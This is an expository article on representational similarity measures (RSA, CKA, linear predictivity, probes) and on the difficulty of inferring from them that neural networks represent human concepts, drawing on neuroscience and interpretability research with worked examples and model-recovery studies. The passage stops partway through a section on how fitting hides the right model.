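# Judging claims that a neural network represents human concepts: lessons from representational similarity in neuroscience

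## Similarity scores and how neuroscience came to use them

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems respond to the same inputs in corresponding ways. The systems may be two brains, two artificial neural networks, or one of each. An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, whose connections are adjusted during training until the program does some task well. Since the late 2000s, neuroscientists have used similarity scores to compare brains with computer models, mostly in research on vision, hoping to learn which models work as the brain does. AI researchers adopted the scores, along with the argument that a network represents human concepts if its internal activity lines up with human categories or with recordings of human brains. That argument can fail in several ways, many of which neuroscientists encountered first.

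In this literature, a representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer of a network or a region of a brain. The input, such as an image or a sentence, is called a stimulus. Philosophers usually also require that a representation stand for something and that the system use it that way. The philosopher of science Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, describes the neuroscientists' sense as "fairly thin and pragmatically oriented". Much of the trouble with similarity scores comes from measuring representations in the neuroscientists' sense and then drawing conclusions about representations in the philosophers' sense.

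### Comparing systems that share no units

A monkey's visual cortex has neurons, a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan of a person's brain has voxels, and a neural network has units. Voxels are blocks of tissue a few millimetres across in which the scanner tracks blood oxygen. Nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron, and there may be no such correspondence, since even two networks of the same design differ unit by unit. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing how each system arranges the stimuli relative to one another, which doesn't require matching individual units.

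Similarity scores are computed from a stimulus-by-unit activity matrix, which records how every unit in a system responds to each stimulus. It has one row per stimulus and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, defines a layer's representation as this matrix. When two systems are shown the same stimuli, each row stands for the same stimulus in both matrices, but the columns may differ in number and meaning.

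Even building the matrix involves choices, such as which voxels to include. Kieval gives an example from fMRI recordings of inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Faces and bodies formed clear groups when the researchers kept only the most responsive voxels, but the grouping almost vanished when they included 10,000.

In a small example of the comparison, system A has two units, system B has one, and both respond to a dog, a cat and a car.

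| Stimulus | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| car | 5 | 4 | 9 |

For each pair of stimuli, we compute the distance between the two responses. In A, the responses to the dog and the car differ by 4 on each unit, so they are √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66 apart. In B, they are 9 apart.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 1 | 2 |
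| dog and car | 5.66 | 9 |
| cat and car | 5 | 7 |

A distance table, which neuroscientists call a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), has an entry for every pair of stimuli. Its size does not depend on the number of units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates one system's distance table with another's, and here the correlation is 0.99.

Labs measure and compare distances in different ways. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two response patterns) as a popular choice. Correlation distance is undefined for a system with a single unit, so the example above uses straight-line distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the rank order of the distances, because a scanner may distort their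 sizes. In the example, the rank orders agree perfectly, so the score rises to 1.

The correlation of 0.99 shows only that both systems put the dog near the cat and the car far from either, in roughly the same proportions. If we swap the dog and the cat in B, so that its responses become 2, 0 and 9, the correlation is still 0.92. There are only six ways to assign B's three responses to the three labels, so one random assignment in six would reproduce A's rank order exactly. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 stimuli before it runs a test that shuffles labels, and they demonstrate it on a set of 92 images, which makes 4,186 pairs.

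A larger set of stimuli would not by itself settle why the car stands apart. The car is a vehicle, but it is also made of metal and full of straight edges. System B could be a light meter pointed at the three photographs, if the car's was the brightest. The distances also do not show how either system produces its responses or what it does with them. The score is near its maximum even though A has a unit that is inactive for both animals and active for the car, and B has no such unit.

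### The other scores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on similarities instead of distances. Subtract from each unit its average response, so that every column of the activity matrix sums to zero. Then score each pair of stimuli by multiplying their responses unit by unit and adding up the products; two stimuli that push the same units the same way get a large positive number. Do this for both systems, and CKA measures how well the two tables of similarities agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought the measure to neural networks. With $X$ and $Y$ for the two centred activity matrices, its linear version is

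$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units with units, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it comes to the same thing as multiplying the two similarity tables entry by entry and adding up. The denominator takes out the overall scale. For systems A and B the fraction is 841.9 over 851.1, which is 0.99 again.

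CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because networks of the same design share their largest directions of variation after training, even when they start from different random settings. Han, Poggio and Cheung note in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) that linear CKA is, under certain conditions, equivalent to RSA with statistically adjusted distance tables.

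Linear predictivity starts from another thought, that a good model of a brain region should contain the ingredients of each neuron's response. For every neuron or voxel, find the weighted sum of network units that comes closest to its responses on some of the stimuli. Then freeze the weights, predict the responses to stimuli that played no part in the fit, and compare the predictions with the recordings. In symbols, the fit chooses weights $W$ to minimise

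$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

where $X$ is the network's activity, $Y$ the brain's, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, or the share of variance that the predictions account for, often for the median neuron.

The score is informative only when it is measured on held-out stimuli. In the example, 2 × (unit 1) + 0.25 × (unit 2) − 2 reproduces B's responses from A's without error, but this is unsurprising because the formula has three adjustable numbers and only three responses to match. Suppose both systems also saw a truck, and A responded (6, 4). The formula predicts 11 for B, and comparing that with B's actual response would be a real test. The score also depends on which system is used to predict the other. Here A can reproduce B's responses, but B, with its single unit, cannot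 reproduce the responses of both of A's units.

A linear probe uses the same method to predict a label. A researcher labels each stimulus as, say, animal or vehicle, trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the units, and checks its accuracy on new stimuli. Neuroscientists call this decoding. A cut-off of 2 on the second unit separates the classes in A, and a cut-off of 5 separates them in B. Success shows that the units carry information about the label, but not how the stimuli are arranged. A probe would succeed on both of the geometries that Kriegeskorte and Kievit sketch, one in which two classes form separate clusters and another in which a boundary divides a single cloud into the two classes.

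Interpreting a similarity score requires a standard for what counts as high. A perfect score of 1 is out of reach because brains differ from one another and recordings are noisy. The ceiling is the score that one brain gets against another, on the same stimuli and with the same measure. A model that reaches it resembles a brain as closely as brains resemble each other. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that this should be the standard target. They distinguish it from what papers often call the noise ceiling, which is how well recordings from one individual agree with repeats from the same individual. The brain-to-brain score is typically lower than the noise ceiling, so models look better against it. For common benchmarks on macaque IT cortex, Feather and colleagues put models at about 90% of the brain-to-brain score.

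Researchers have no agreed way to calculate the ceiling. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) calculated it in two ways for ten people who watched short videos in a scanner. They compared one person with another, then compared each person with the average of the other nine. The second method, which removes noise by averaging, gave a substantially higher ceiling.

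### From a method to a league table

The inventors of representational similarity analysis (RSA) credited psychology, where researchers had long studied people's judgements of similarity. Kieval traces the method to connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with artificial networks, whose researchers read meaning from clusters of activity. In 2008 Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini used RSA to compare fMRI responses to pictures of objects with computational models of widely varying complexity, without having to match the models' units to voxels.

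Six years later, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested new models of IT cortex. They showed 5,760 images to two macaques and recorded from 168 IT sites. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, in varying poses against an unrelated background. The team then generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image. They measured how well a linear probe on each network's top layer sorted the images into categories, and how well that layer predicted responses at the IT sites. Networks that categorised better also tended to predict the IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among some 2,000 networks with random settings, and 0.78 among another 2,000 that the team had tuned for categorisation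 without using neural data.

So they built a larger network and tuned it on different objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the non-noise variance in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7% in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. They also built a distance table from the network's fitted predictions, and it agreed with the IT table almost as well as one half of the recording sites agreed with the other.

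They also tested the rival explanation that any model sorting the images correctly would predict IT. A hypothetical model consisting only of the correct category labels predicted IT better than chance but much less accurately than the network did, so categories alone could not account for the match.

The result was striking because only the final weighted sum had been fitted to brain data. Yamins and colleagues took it to suggest that pressure to perform had shaped the visual cortex. In the research programme that followed, scientists trained networks on tasks, scored them against brain data, and treated the training and architecture of the highest-scoring networks as hints about biology.

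Brain-Score, a public benchmark that began in 2018, turned the programme into a ranking of models. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that ranked models by the average of four scores: how well a model predicted responses in V4, how well it predicted responses in IT, how closely it matched people's choices in a recognition task, and how closely it matched the timing of IT responses. The benchmark later grew to dozens of metrics and added language areas of the brain. Averaging that many metrics can produce odd rankings. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that the two models at the top of the vision ranking were there because of their behavioural scores, and stood 71st and 75th on neural scores alone.

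Some researchers went on to draw conclusions about the brain's mechanisms. Han and colleagues cite two studies whose conclusions are in some tension. One argued for recurrent connections (loops that feed activity back) in the visual pathway, partly because recurrent networks predicted the pathway's activity better. The other took the good scores of purely feedforward networks as a sign that feedforward connections are important in the brain.

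The link between task performance and brain-likeness has since weakened. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that on three benchmarks, networks' alignment with primate vision levelled off, and in some cases fell, as they reached human or superhuman accuracy. Comparisons have also grown larger. *scaling brain models* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) covers more than 600 models and eight datasets from four kinds of recording.

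Meanwhile, researchers had begun using the measures to compare artificial networks with each other. Kornblith and colleagues, who cited the RSA literature as an inspiration, asked whether two networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, learn similar representations, and which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. CKA identified the corresponding layers where earlier measures had failed. By the time of Klabunde and colleagues' survey, researchers were using such scores to study how networks learn, what changes when they get wider or deeper, and how an update alters a model. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less, defines CKA alongside a newer variant that counts only pairs of stimuli that are near neighbours in both systems.

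Nili and colleagues warned in 2014 that explaining some of the variance in a brain region is "a very low bar", because many models will clear it. Two later studies gave more reason for concern. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with recordings from their ten viewers and found that, for most visual regions, several models with very different designs and training tied with the best. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared task-trained recurrent networks with two collections of neural recordings and found that which networks scored as closer to the brain depended on the similarity measure.

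Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, face the same difficulty when they report that a network has a human concept. Their evidence may be that a probe recovers the label "animal" from a layer's activity, that the distances between words in a language model correlate with people's ratings of how similar the words are, or that an internal feature becomes active on exactly the inputs a person would file under the concept. In each case, researchers choose a set of stimuli, find a match across them, and infer from the match what the network represents. RSA has involved this inference from the start because, as Kieval points out, it inherited from connectionism the use of similarity in a space of activity to measure what a representation is about. A classifier can also exploit information that the rest of the system never uses. Even if system B is a light meter,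 a probe trained on it will find "animal" below a cut-off of 5.

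## Stating what the network is claimed to represent

"The network represents the concept dog" can mean at least five things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. Researchers have often not said which one they mean. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the machine-learning literature for being vague about what it means for a network to represent a human concept, and therefore offering anecdotes where it needed testable hypotheses.

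### Five claims about dogs

The least demanding claim is that an observer can read "dog" out of the network's activity. A linear probe supports this claim if it can distinguish photographs of dogs from other photographs, including new ones in unfamiliar settings. If the probe misses dogs indoors and labels cats on grass as dogs, it has learned to detect grass. *Use and usability* (2026), which grades the concepts of representation used in several fields, puts the concept behind this claim at the lowest level. Under this concept, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, even if the information never affects behaviour. For example, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

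A linear probe's failure to find a concept is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, because the network may encode the information in a form the probe cannot read. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which computes correctly on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate states of the computation are unreadable to anyone without the key.

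A claim about distances is a claim that the network places dogs, relative to other things, roughly where people place them: near wolves, further from cats, and a long way from cars. The evidence for it is a high RSA correlation with people's similarity ratings, close to the ceiling. This evidence is much weaker if a crude rival, such as a score for furriness, does equally well. Even a strong match doesn't show which property of the dogs each system tracks. Grujičić points out in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that things with similar shapes often have similar textures. People recognise objects largely by shape and convolutional networks often by texture, so people could place dogs near wolves because of their outline while a network does so because of their coat.

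Someone might instead mean that the network has the same features as people. For example, a unit or direction for dogs, or for muzzles and tails, might correspond to a neuron or a psychological dimension in us. If the direction coincides with a single unit and carries meaning for the system, it is a privileged axis. Matching distances can't establish such a correspondence. Rotating all of a layer's activity preserves every straight-line distance, but a unit that responded only to dogs may then respond to a blend of dogs and staircases. Better evidence would be a unit-to-unit match, found on some pictures and confirmed on others, in which the unit responds to every breed of dog but not to foxes. A unit that also responds to foxes and doormats would count against the claim. The 2023 critique found the case for single-unit concepts very weak, since the units often responded only weakly to their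 supposed concept and did not share its functional role.

Being able to decode a feature from a network does not establish that the network represents that feature. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary code for numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because a systematic mapping connects the two codes, even though the two codes express numbers differently.

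A claim that a network represents a human concept may also be a claim about how the network uses it. A person who takes an animal for a dog will call it a dog, expect it to bark, and perhaps hesitate before patting it. To show that a network uses its dog feature in this way, a researcher has to change the feature and observe how the network's behavior changes. If removing the feature stops the network from naming dogs and from answering that the animal barks, but leaves its answers about cats unchanged, that is good evidence. If only the naming changes, the researcher has shown only that the network uses the feature to name dogs. If nothing changes, the claim is doubtful, although a second pathway may be serving the same function.

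The most ambitious claim is that the same algorithm produces the concept in the network and the brain. Grujičić applies a standard from the philosophy of science: parts of the model must correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism, and dependencies between the model's parts must correspond to causal relations in the brain. Matching intermediate stages would support the claim, especially if disrupting them had matching effects. If disrupting the processing of outlines made people miss dogs but did not affect the network, the algorithms would differ even if their final layers looked alike. Any two systems differ in some detail, so the claim must also specify a level of description. Cao and Yamins, whom Grujičić criticises, hold that convolutional networks already resemble the visual system closely enough at a suitably abstract level. Grujičić replies that nobody has established which properties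 of the activity matter for recognition, and that until someone does, we cannot say which mechanism the two share.

One of these claims can be true of a network without the earlier ones being true. Lampinen and colleagues compared small networks that had learned either easy or hard functions of the same inputs. Networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another, as measured by RSA, than to networks trained only on easier tasks. A network could therefore use "dog" much as people do and still get an unimpressive distance score.

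### Why activity and decoding are not enough

Neuroscientists encountered the problem of inferring content from activity early on. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) described an "epidemic" of what he called reverse inference. Researchers see in a scan that a brain area is active, and conclude that a mental process is occurring because earlier studies found the area active during that process. As a deductive argument, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but it can still be useful as evidence, with a weight that depends on how selective the area is for that process.

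Poldrack worked this out for a region of the left frontal lobe in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Bayes' theorem turns these rates into a probability:

$$P(\text{language}\mid\text{active})=\frac{0.19\,p}{0.19\,p+0.085\,(1-p)}$$

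where $p$ is how likely language processing was before anyone looked at the scan. Starting from 0.5, activity raises the probability to 0.69. The odds have gone up by a factor of 2.3, which by the usual convention is weak evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to a "dog unit" that is active for 90% of dog photographs and 30% of the rest. If one photograph in a hundred shows a dog, only about 3% of the photographs that activate the unit show dogs. A researcher who displays only the dog photographs that excite the unit leaves out how often other photographs excite it, which readers need to know to judge whether it represents dogs.

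Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that decoding invites a subtler version of the same mistake, even though a probe has to separate dogs from everything else in the test. They call it the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The usual defence is that a linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, roughly as a downstream neuron does, so the brain can use whatever the classifier can use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain ignores.

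Visual motion shows how decoding accuracy can mislead. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one fMRI study a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, so choosing the most decodable region would have picked the wrong one. A failure to decode can mislead too. In macaques, fMRI decoding found no information about whose face the animal was seeing in patches of cortex where single-neuron recordings clearly show that information.

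Ritchie and colleagues think it helps somewhat to show that the decoded information predicts behaviour, but a region can carry information that merely accompanies what the brain is using. They prefer to derive predictions from a psychological model. If recognition works by comparing evidence with a boundary, then people should be fastest to classify photographs that are far on the dog side of a classifier's boundary, and experiments on object categorisation have found that pattern. These results are still correlational, and they do not think such results suffice by themselves. Interpretability research has the same history. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, and warn that researchers still need to consider what follows from its presence.

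### Decoding together with a causal effect

Many neuroscientists accept a two-part criterion, which Lampinen and colleagues adopt and credit to a 2022 paper by Cao. Activity counts as a representation of something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the activity, and if intervening on the activity changes behaviour in the expected way. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network is shown a dog. The pattern meets both parts of the criterion if inducing it while the network processes a picture of an empty street makes the network output "dog".

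*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) splits the decoding part into finer conditions, which *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) develops into a general framework. Activity should be sensitive to dogs, specific enough to change with the presence of a dog even when furriness is held constant, and invariant to things like lighting and pose. The causal part is called functionality. All of these conditions come in degrees, so "represents dogs" may be more true of one layer than of another.

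Some philosophers add a third condition. Harding (2023), writing about language models, requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. For example, the dog pattern should sometimes occur for a fox, and the network should then treat the fox as a dog. The reasoning is that if representing explains success, misrepresenting should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the other two but drops this one, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

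Researchers agree less on the criterion than its popularity suggests. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"*, Favela and Machery (2024) report surveys in which neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers were comfortable saying that a brain area "responds to" a stimulus or "carries information" about it, but were on average unsure whether it represents the stimulus.

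Tests of the causal part can also miss important features, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same decoding and clustering tools whose results they want to check. Lampinen and colleagues note that a successful intervention confirms that the chosen feature matters, but that features the tools missed may matter as much, and that a strong enough intervention on one feature can mask the effects of the others.

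### Naming what the evidence cannot separate

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim about a network's internals should name three things: the quantity estimated (the estimand), the interventions allowed, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines its value. An explanation may be identifiable only up to an equivalence class, meaning that the evidence determines the class but not which explanation within it is correct.

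In the running example, the claim "layer 12 represents dog" might be spelled out as follows. The quantity is the average drop in the probability of the answer "dog" when a researcher removes a particular direction from layer 12, measured over photographs that each show one animal. Removing that direction is the only intervention allowed. If every dog in the photographs was a furry pet, the surviving explanations include "the direction stands for dogs", "it stands for pets", and "it stands for fur together with a muzzle". Adding photographs of wolves and hairless dogs would rule out some of these explanations.

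Joshi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. An observer can look at the filings, weigh them and pick them up without finding any difference, but bringing a magnet near makes the difference obvious. The available interactions limit what the observer can discover. Similarly, two explanations of a network may agree on every probe and every distance table until someone tries an intervention, or a new kind of picture, on which they disagree.

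The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation sorts evidence into three levels. The lowest is association, such as whether some activity in the network goes along with dogs. The next is intervention, such as whether changing that activity changes the network's answers. The highest is the counterfactual about a single case, such as whether the network would have answered differently for a particular photograph had the activity been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify claims at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as going beyond what their method supported. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which the researchers who used them may not have intended.

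The proposal from Joshi and colleagues is stricter than the neuroscientists' criterion in one respect. If adding a certain direction reliably makes a network output "dog", and a probe can detect dogs from the same direction, Lampinen and colleagues would say that the direction represents dogs. Joshi and colleagues would call it a control handle, because it may mix several concepts or change the output through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary photographs. Before saying "represents", they would want evidence that the direction is a stable variable in the network's own computation, for instance that its effects carry over to new kinds of input and are limited to dogs. Their caution seems right for claims about human concepts, because a person's concept of a dog also carries over to new kinds of input.

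### What counts as a concept

Like "represents", the word "concept" has no settled meaning. In research on learning causal variables from data, a concept is a human-interpretable factor that helped produce the data and that someone could imagine changing while the other factors stay fixed. For example, they could imagine replacing the dog in a picture with a cat and keeping the lawn. Interpretability researchers more often talk about features, which may mean single units, directions in activity, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a trained tool that rewrites activity as a few active features out of many), or nodes in a circuit. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" in a purely geometric sense and treat what a feature means as a separate empirical question.

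Philosophical definitions of a concept are stricter. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for being a concept into tests. The networks of the time passed several of these tests but failed the ones about causality, which later intervention studies address in much more depth.

A network may also have concepts for which people have no word. A feature might respond to dogs, wolves seen from the front and certain rugs because grouping them is useful for the network's task. A researcher looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably label it "dog". Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto alien structure in this way, and suggest that some structure will need new words. They cite work on the chess program AlphaZero, whose concepts helped grandmasters improve. That result suggests that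 a concept can be worth finding even if humans don't already have it. It also means that a network can do well at a human task without having the human concept, so researchers should state whether they are claiming that the network can do the task or that it has the concept.

Some researchers think much of this precision is unnecessary. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in December 2025 for a pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a measurable task as a stand-in for the real goal and judge methods by how well they do on it. On this view, if a direction lets a company filter dogs out of a picture feed, that is enough to call it a "dog" direction. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass there but fail in the real setting. For example, a direction that represents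 furry pets might pass a test on pictures of furry dogs but miss hairless dogs in the real feed.

The pragmatists have a fair point about the filter, since the company can test it on more pictures without asking what the direction means. Joshi and colleagues accept that different jobs need different degrees of identification, and that sorting inputs into two classes requires much less than editing one item of a network's knowledge. They also concede that extensive robustness testing helps make a method reliable, and that they have yet to show their own framework's value by using it to predict failures.

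## Testing whether a comparison can tell rival models apart

A high score supports a model only if its rivals would have scored lower. When neuroscientists scored large collections of networks against the same brain recordings, rival networks often scored about equally well. The networks might be equally good models of the brain, or the scoring might be too coarse to separate them. Researchers can find out which by running the same analysis on a system whose workings they already know.

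### Very different networks, nearly equal scores

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with fMRI recordings of human IT cortex. The recordings came from 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between about 1.2 million and 138 million weights, and all had learned to sort photographs into the same 1,000 categories. The team also made an untrained copy of each network by replacing its weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread.

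The team used RSA with two rounds of fitting. For each layer, they found the 100 directions in which the layer's activity varied most across a separate set of photographs, and made a distance table for each direction. They weighted those tables to match the IT table as closely as possible, then weighted the layers in the same way, and tested the result on people and pictures that neither fit had used. The table below shows how much of the explainable variance in the IT distances the networks accounted for on average. Explainable variance is the part of the variance in one person's data that other people's data can predict.

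| Networks | Weighting whole layers only | Also weighting directions within layers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | about 20% | 48% |

Fitting an untrained network raised its score about as much as training it. When the networks were both trained and fitted, three of the nine did not differ significantly from the ceiling, and the differences among all nine were no larger than those among the people. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at sorting photographs predicted its score. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, had the lowest score of the nine when untrained and unfitted, and the highest when trained and fitted.

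The fitting had removed differences between the networks. When the team weighted only whole layers, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people do, but after the full fit none did. The same nine networks also did well when refitted to V1, although V1 and IT arrange the 62 pictures very differently. Storrs and colleagues concluded that what the networks share, a deep feedforward series of filters that each process a small patch of the image, matters more than how they differ. That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open which of the shared properties is responsible.

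Comparisons of larger collections of models still produced ties. Conwell and colleagues compared 224 models in *Nature Communications* in 2024. According to Höfling and colleagues' summary, vastly different architectures achieved similar scores, and the variety of images in a model's training had the most consistent influence.

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with ten viewers across 19 visual regions. They used 1,000 three-second clips to fit the models and 102 to test them. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn from video by predicting hidden parts of it, had the best overall scores. Versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and a model that reconstructs the three-dimensional layout of a scene scored nearly as well. These models have little in common in design, training data or task.

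On linear predictivity, the best models in most regions matched or beat the brain-to-brain score, which measures how well one person's brain predicts another's. In region LO1, one CLIP network reached 133% of the brain-to-brain score on linear predictivity but 62% on RSA. A model can exceed 100% because one person's scan is full of measurement noise and a network's activity has none. It can also do so without predicting very well, since the best model in V1 reached 110% while accounting for only 17% of the variance.

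### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han and colleagues used a trained artificial network, the target, in place of the brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers while it processed 3,200 images of the kind that Brain-Score uses for IT. Then they tested whether the usual scores could be used to identify the target's architecture among six candidates. Three candidates were convolutional, one was recurrent, one was a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from every part of an image, and one was a mixer, which combines patches of the image through ordinary dense connections. In nearly every case, the correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but was trained from different random initial weights.

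The test had no measurement noise and included the correct architecture among the candidates, which are better conditions than any brain experiment has. Linear predictivity still scored the wrong architecture highest for several layers in three of the targets. For some layers of ResNet18, a network with no feedback loops, the highest-scoring candidate was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain would have reported evidence of recurrent connections that didn't exist, and researchers have used predictivity scores to argue for recurrence in the real visual pathway. CKA scored the correct architecture highest for every target, though some wrong candidates came close.

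To measure how clearly a score separates the right candidate from the others, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{right}}-\overline{\text{score}}_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{score}_{\text{right}}+\overline{\text{score}}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where the bar marks an average over the wrong candidates. If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.14. If they average 0.2, it is 0.6. An index of 0 means that the right architecture does no better than a typical wrong one. Because the index uses an average, it can be comfortably positive even when the analysis gives the wrong answer. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.8, one wrong candidate scores 0.85 and the other four score 0.5. The index is 0.17, and the winner is wrong. Anyone who reports the index should also report how often the right candidate came first.

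The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for pictures of texture and noise, even in early layers, which correspond to the visual areas that neuroscientists often study with textures. It was at least as high for photographs collected from the web as for photographs from the data set used to train the networks. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, so its small size may explain part of its lower index.

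Han and colleagues also ran a harder, more realistic test, since researchers don't expect any candidate model to be an exact copy of the brain. They removed the target's own architecture from the list and tried to identify only its family, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates. The two families' scores overlapped heavily. For ResNet34, a convolutional target, CKA showed no significant difference between the families in seven layers, and linear predictivity showed none in six.

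In a further comparison, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Even a near-copy of the system being predicted scored no higher, which suggests that these scores have little room to show that another model matches the cortex better.

### Model recovery with realistic data

Han and colleagues' networks gave exactly the same response every time they saw an image, whereas people's responses vary. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a recovery test that included human-like variability. They used the THINGS odd-one-out data set, which contains 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. For each choice, a person saw three photographs and picked the one that didn't belong.

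A network can make the same choice. Take its responses to the three photographs, find the most similar pair, and call the third photograph the odd one out. To improve the match with people, researchers usually let each network adjust its responses first by multiplying them by a fitted matrix $W$. With $X$ for the network's activity, the table of similarities becomes

$$S = XWW^{\top}X^{\top}$$

and the probability of choosing photograph $a$ out of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

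$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The more alike $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely $a$ is to be the odd one out. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are.

1. Fit each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices, so that each gets its own $W$.
2. Adjust $T$ until each network's choices vary as much as people's do. A person agrees with the majority of other people on 67.8% of trials.
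3. Pick one network to be the truth, and draw artificial choices from it for new sets of three photographs.
4. Treat those choices as if they had come from people. All 20 networks, including the true one, go back to their original activity and fit a new $W$.
5. Test every network on photographs that played no part in the fitting, and record which one predicts best.
6. Repeat with each network as the truth and with 30 random samples of photographs, which makes 600 simulated experiments for each size of data set.

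The recovery accuracy is the share of those experiments in which the true network won. Guessing would give 5%.

With a few thousand choices to learn from, recovery of the true network stayed below 20%. It was below 50% with 100,000 choices, the size Avitan and Golan give for a typical small-scale experiment, and below 80% even with 4.2 million. When they added ten more networks to the list, recovery levelled off near 70%. The comparison was not much more reliable for broader questions. In the larger set, the winner belonged to the same architectural family as the true network (convolutional or transformer) only about 70% of the time.

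The errors were also systematic. A CLIP network repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated, and four of the 20 networks ranked, on average, below second on their own data. Simulating more participants wouldn't fix this bias, and a researcher couldn't detect it from the rankings alone.

### How fitting hides the right model

Two networks might both encode how large an object is and whether it is alive. In network P, size accounts for most of the variation in activity, and in network Q, being alive does. If people's choices depend mostly on whether things are alive, Q predicts those choices well and P doesn't. But if we fit a matrix for each network that can scale any direction in its activity up or down, P's matrix scales size down and being alive up, and the two networks make nearly the same predictions.

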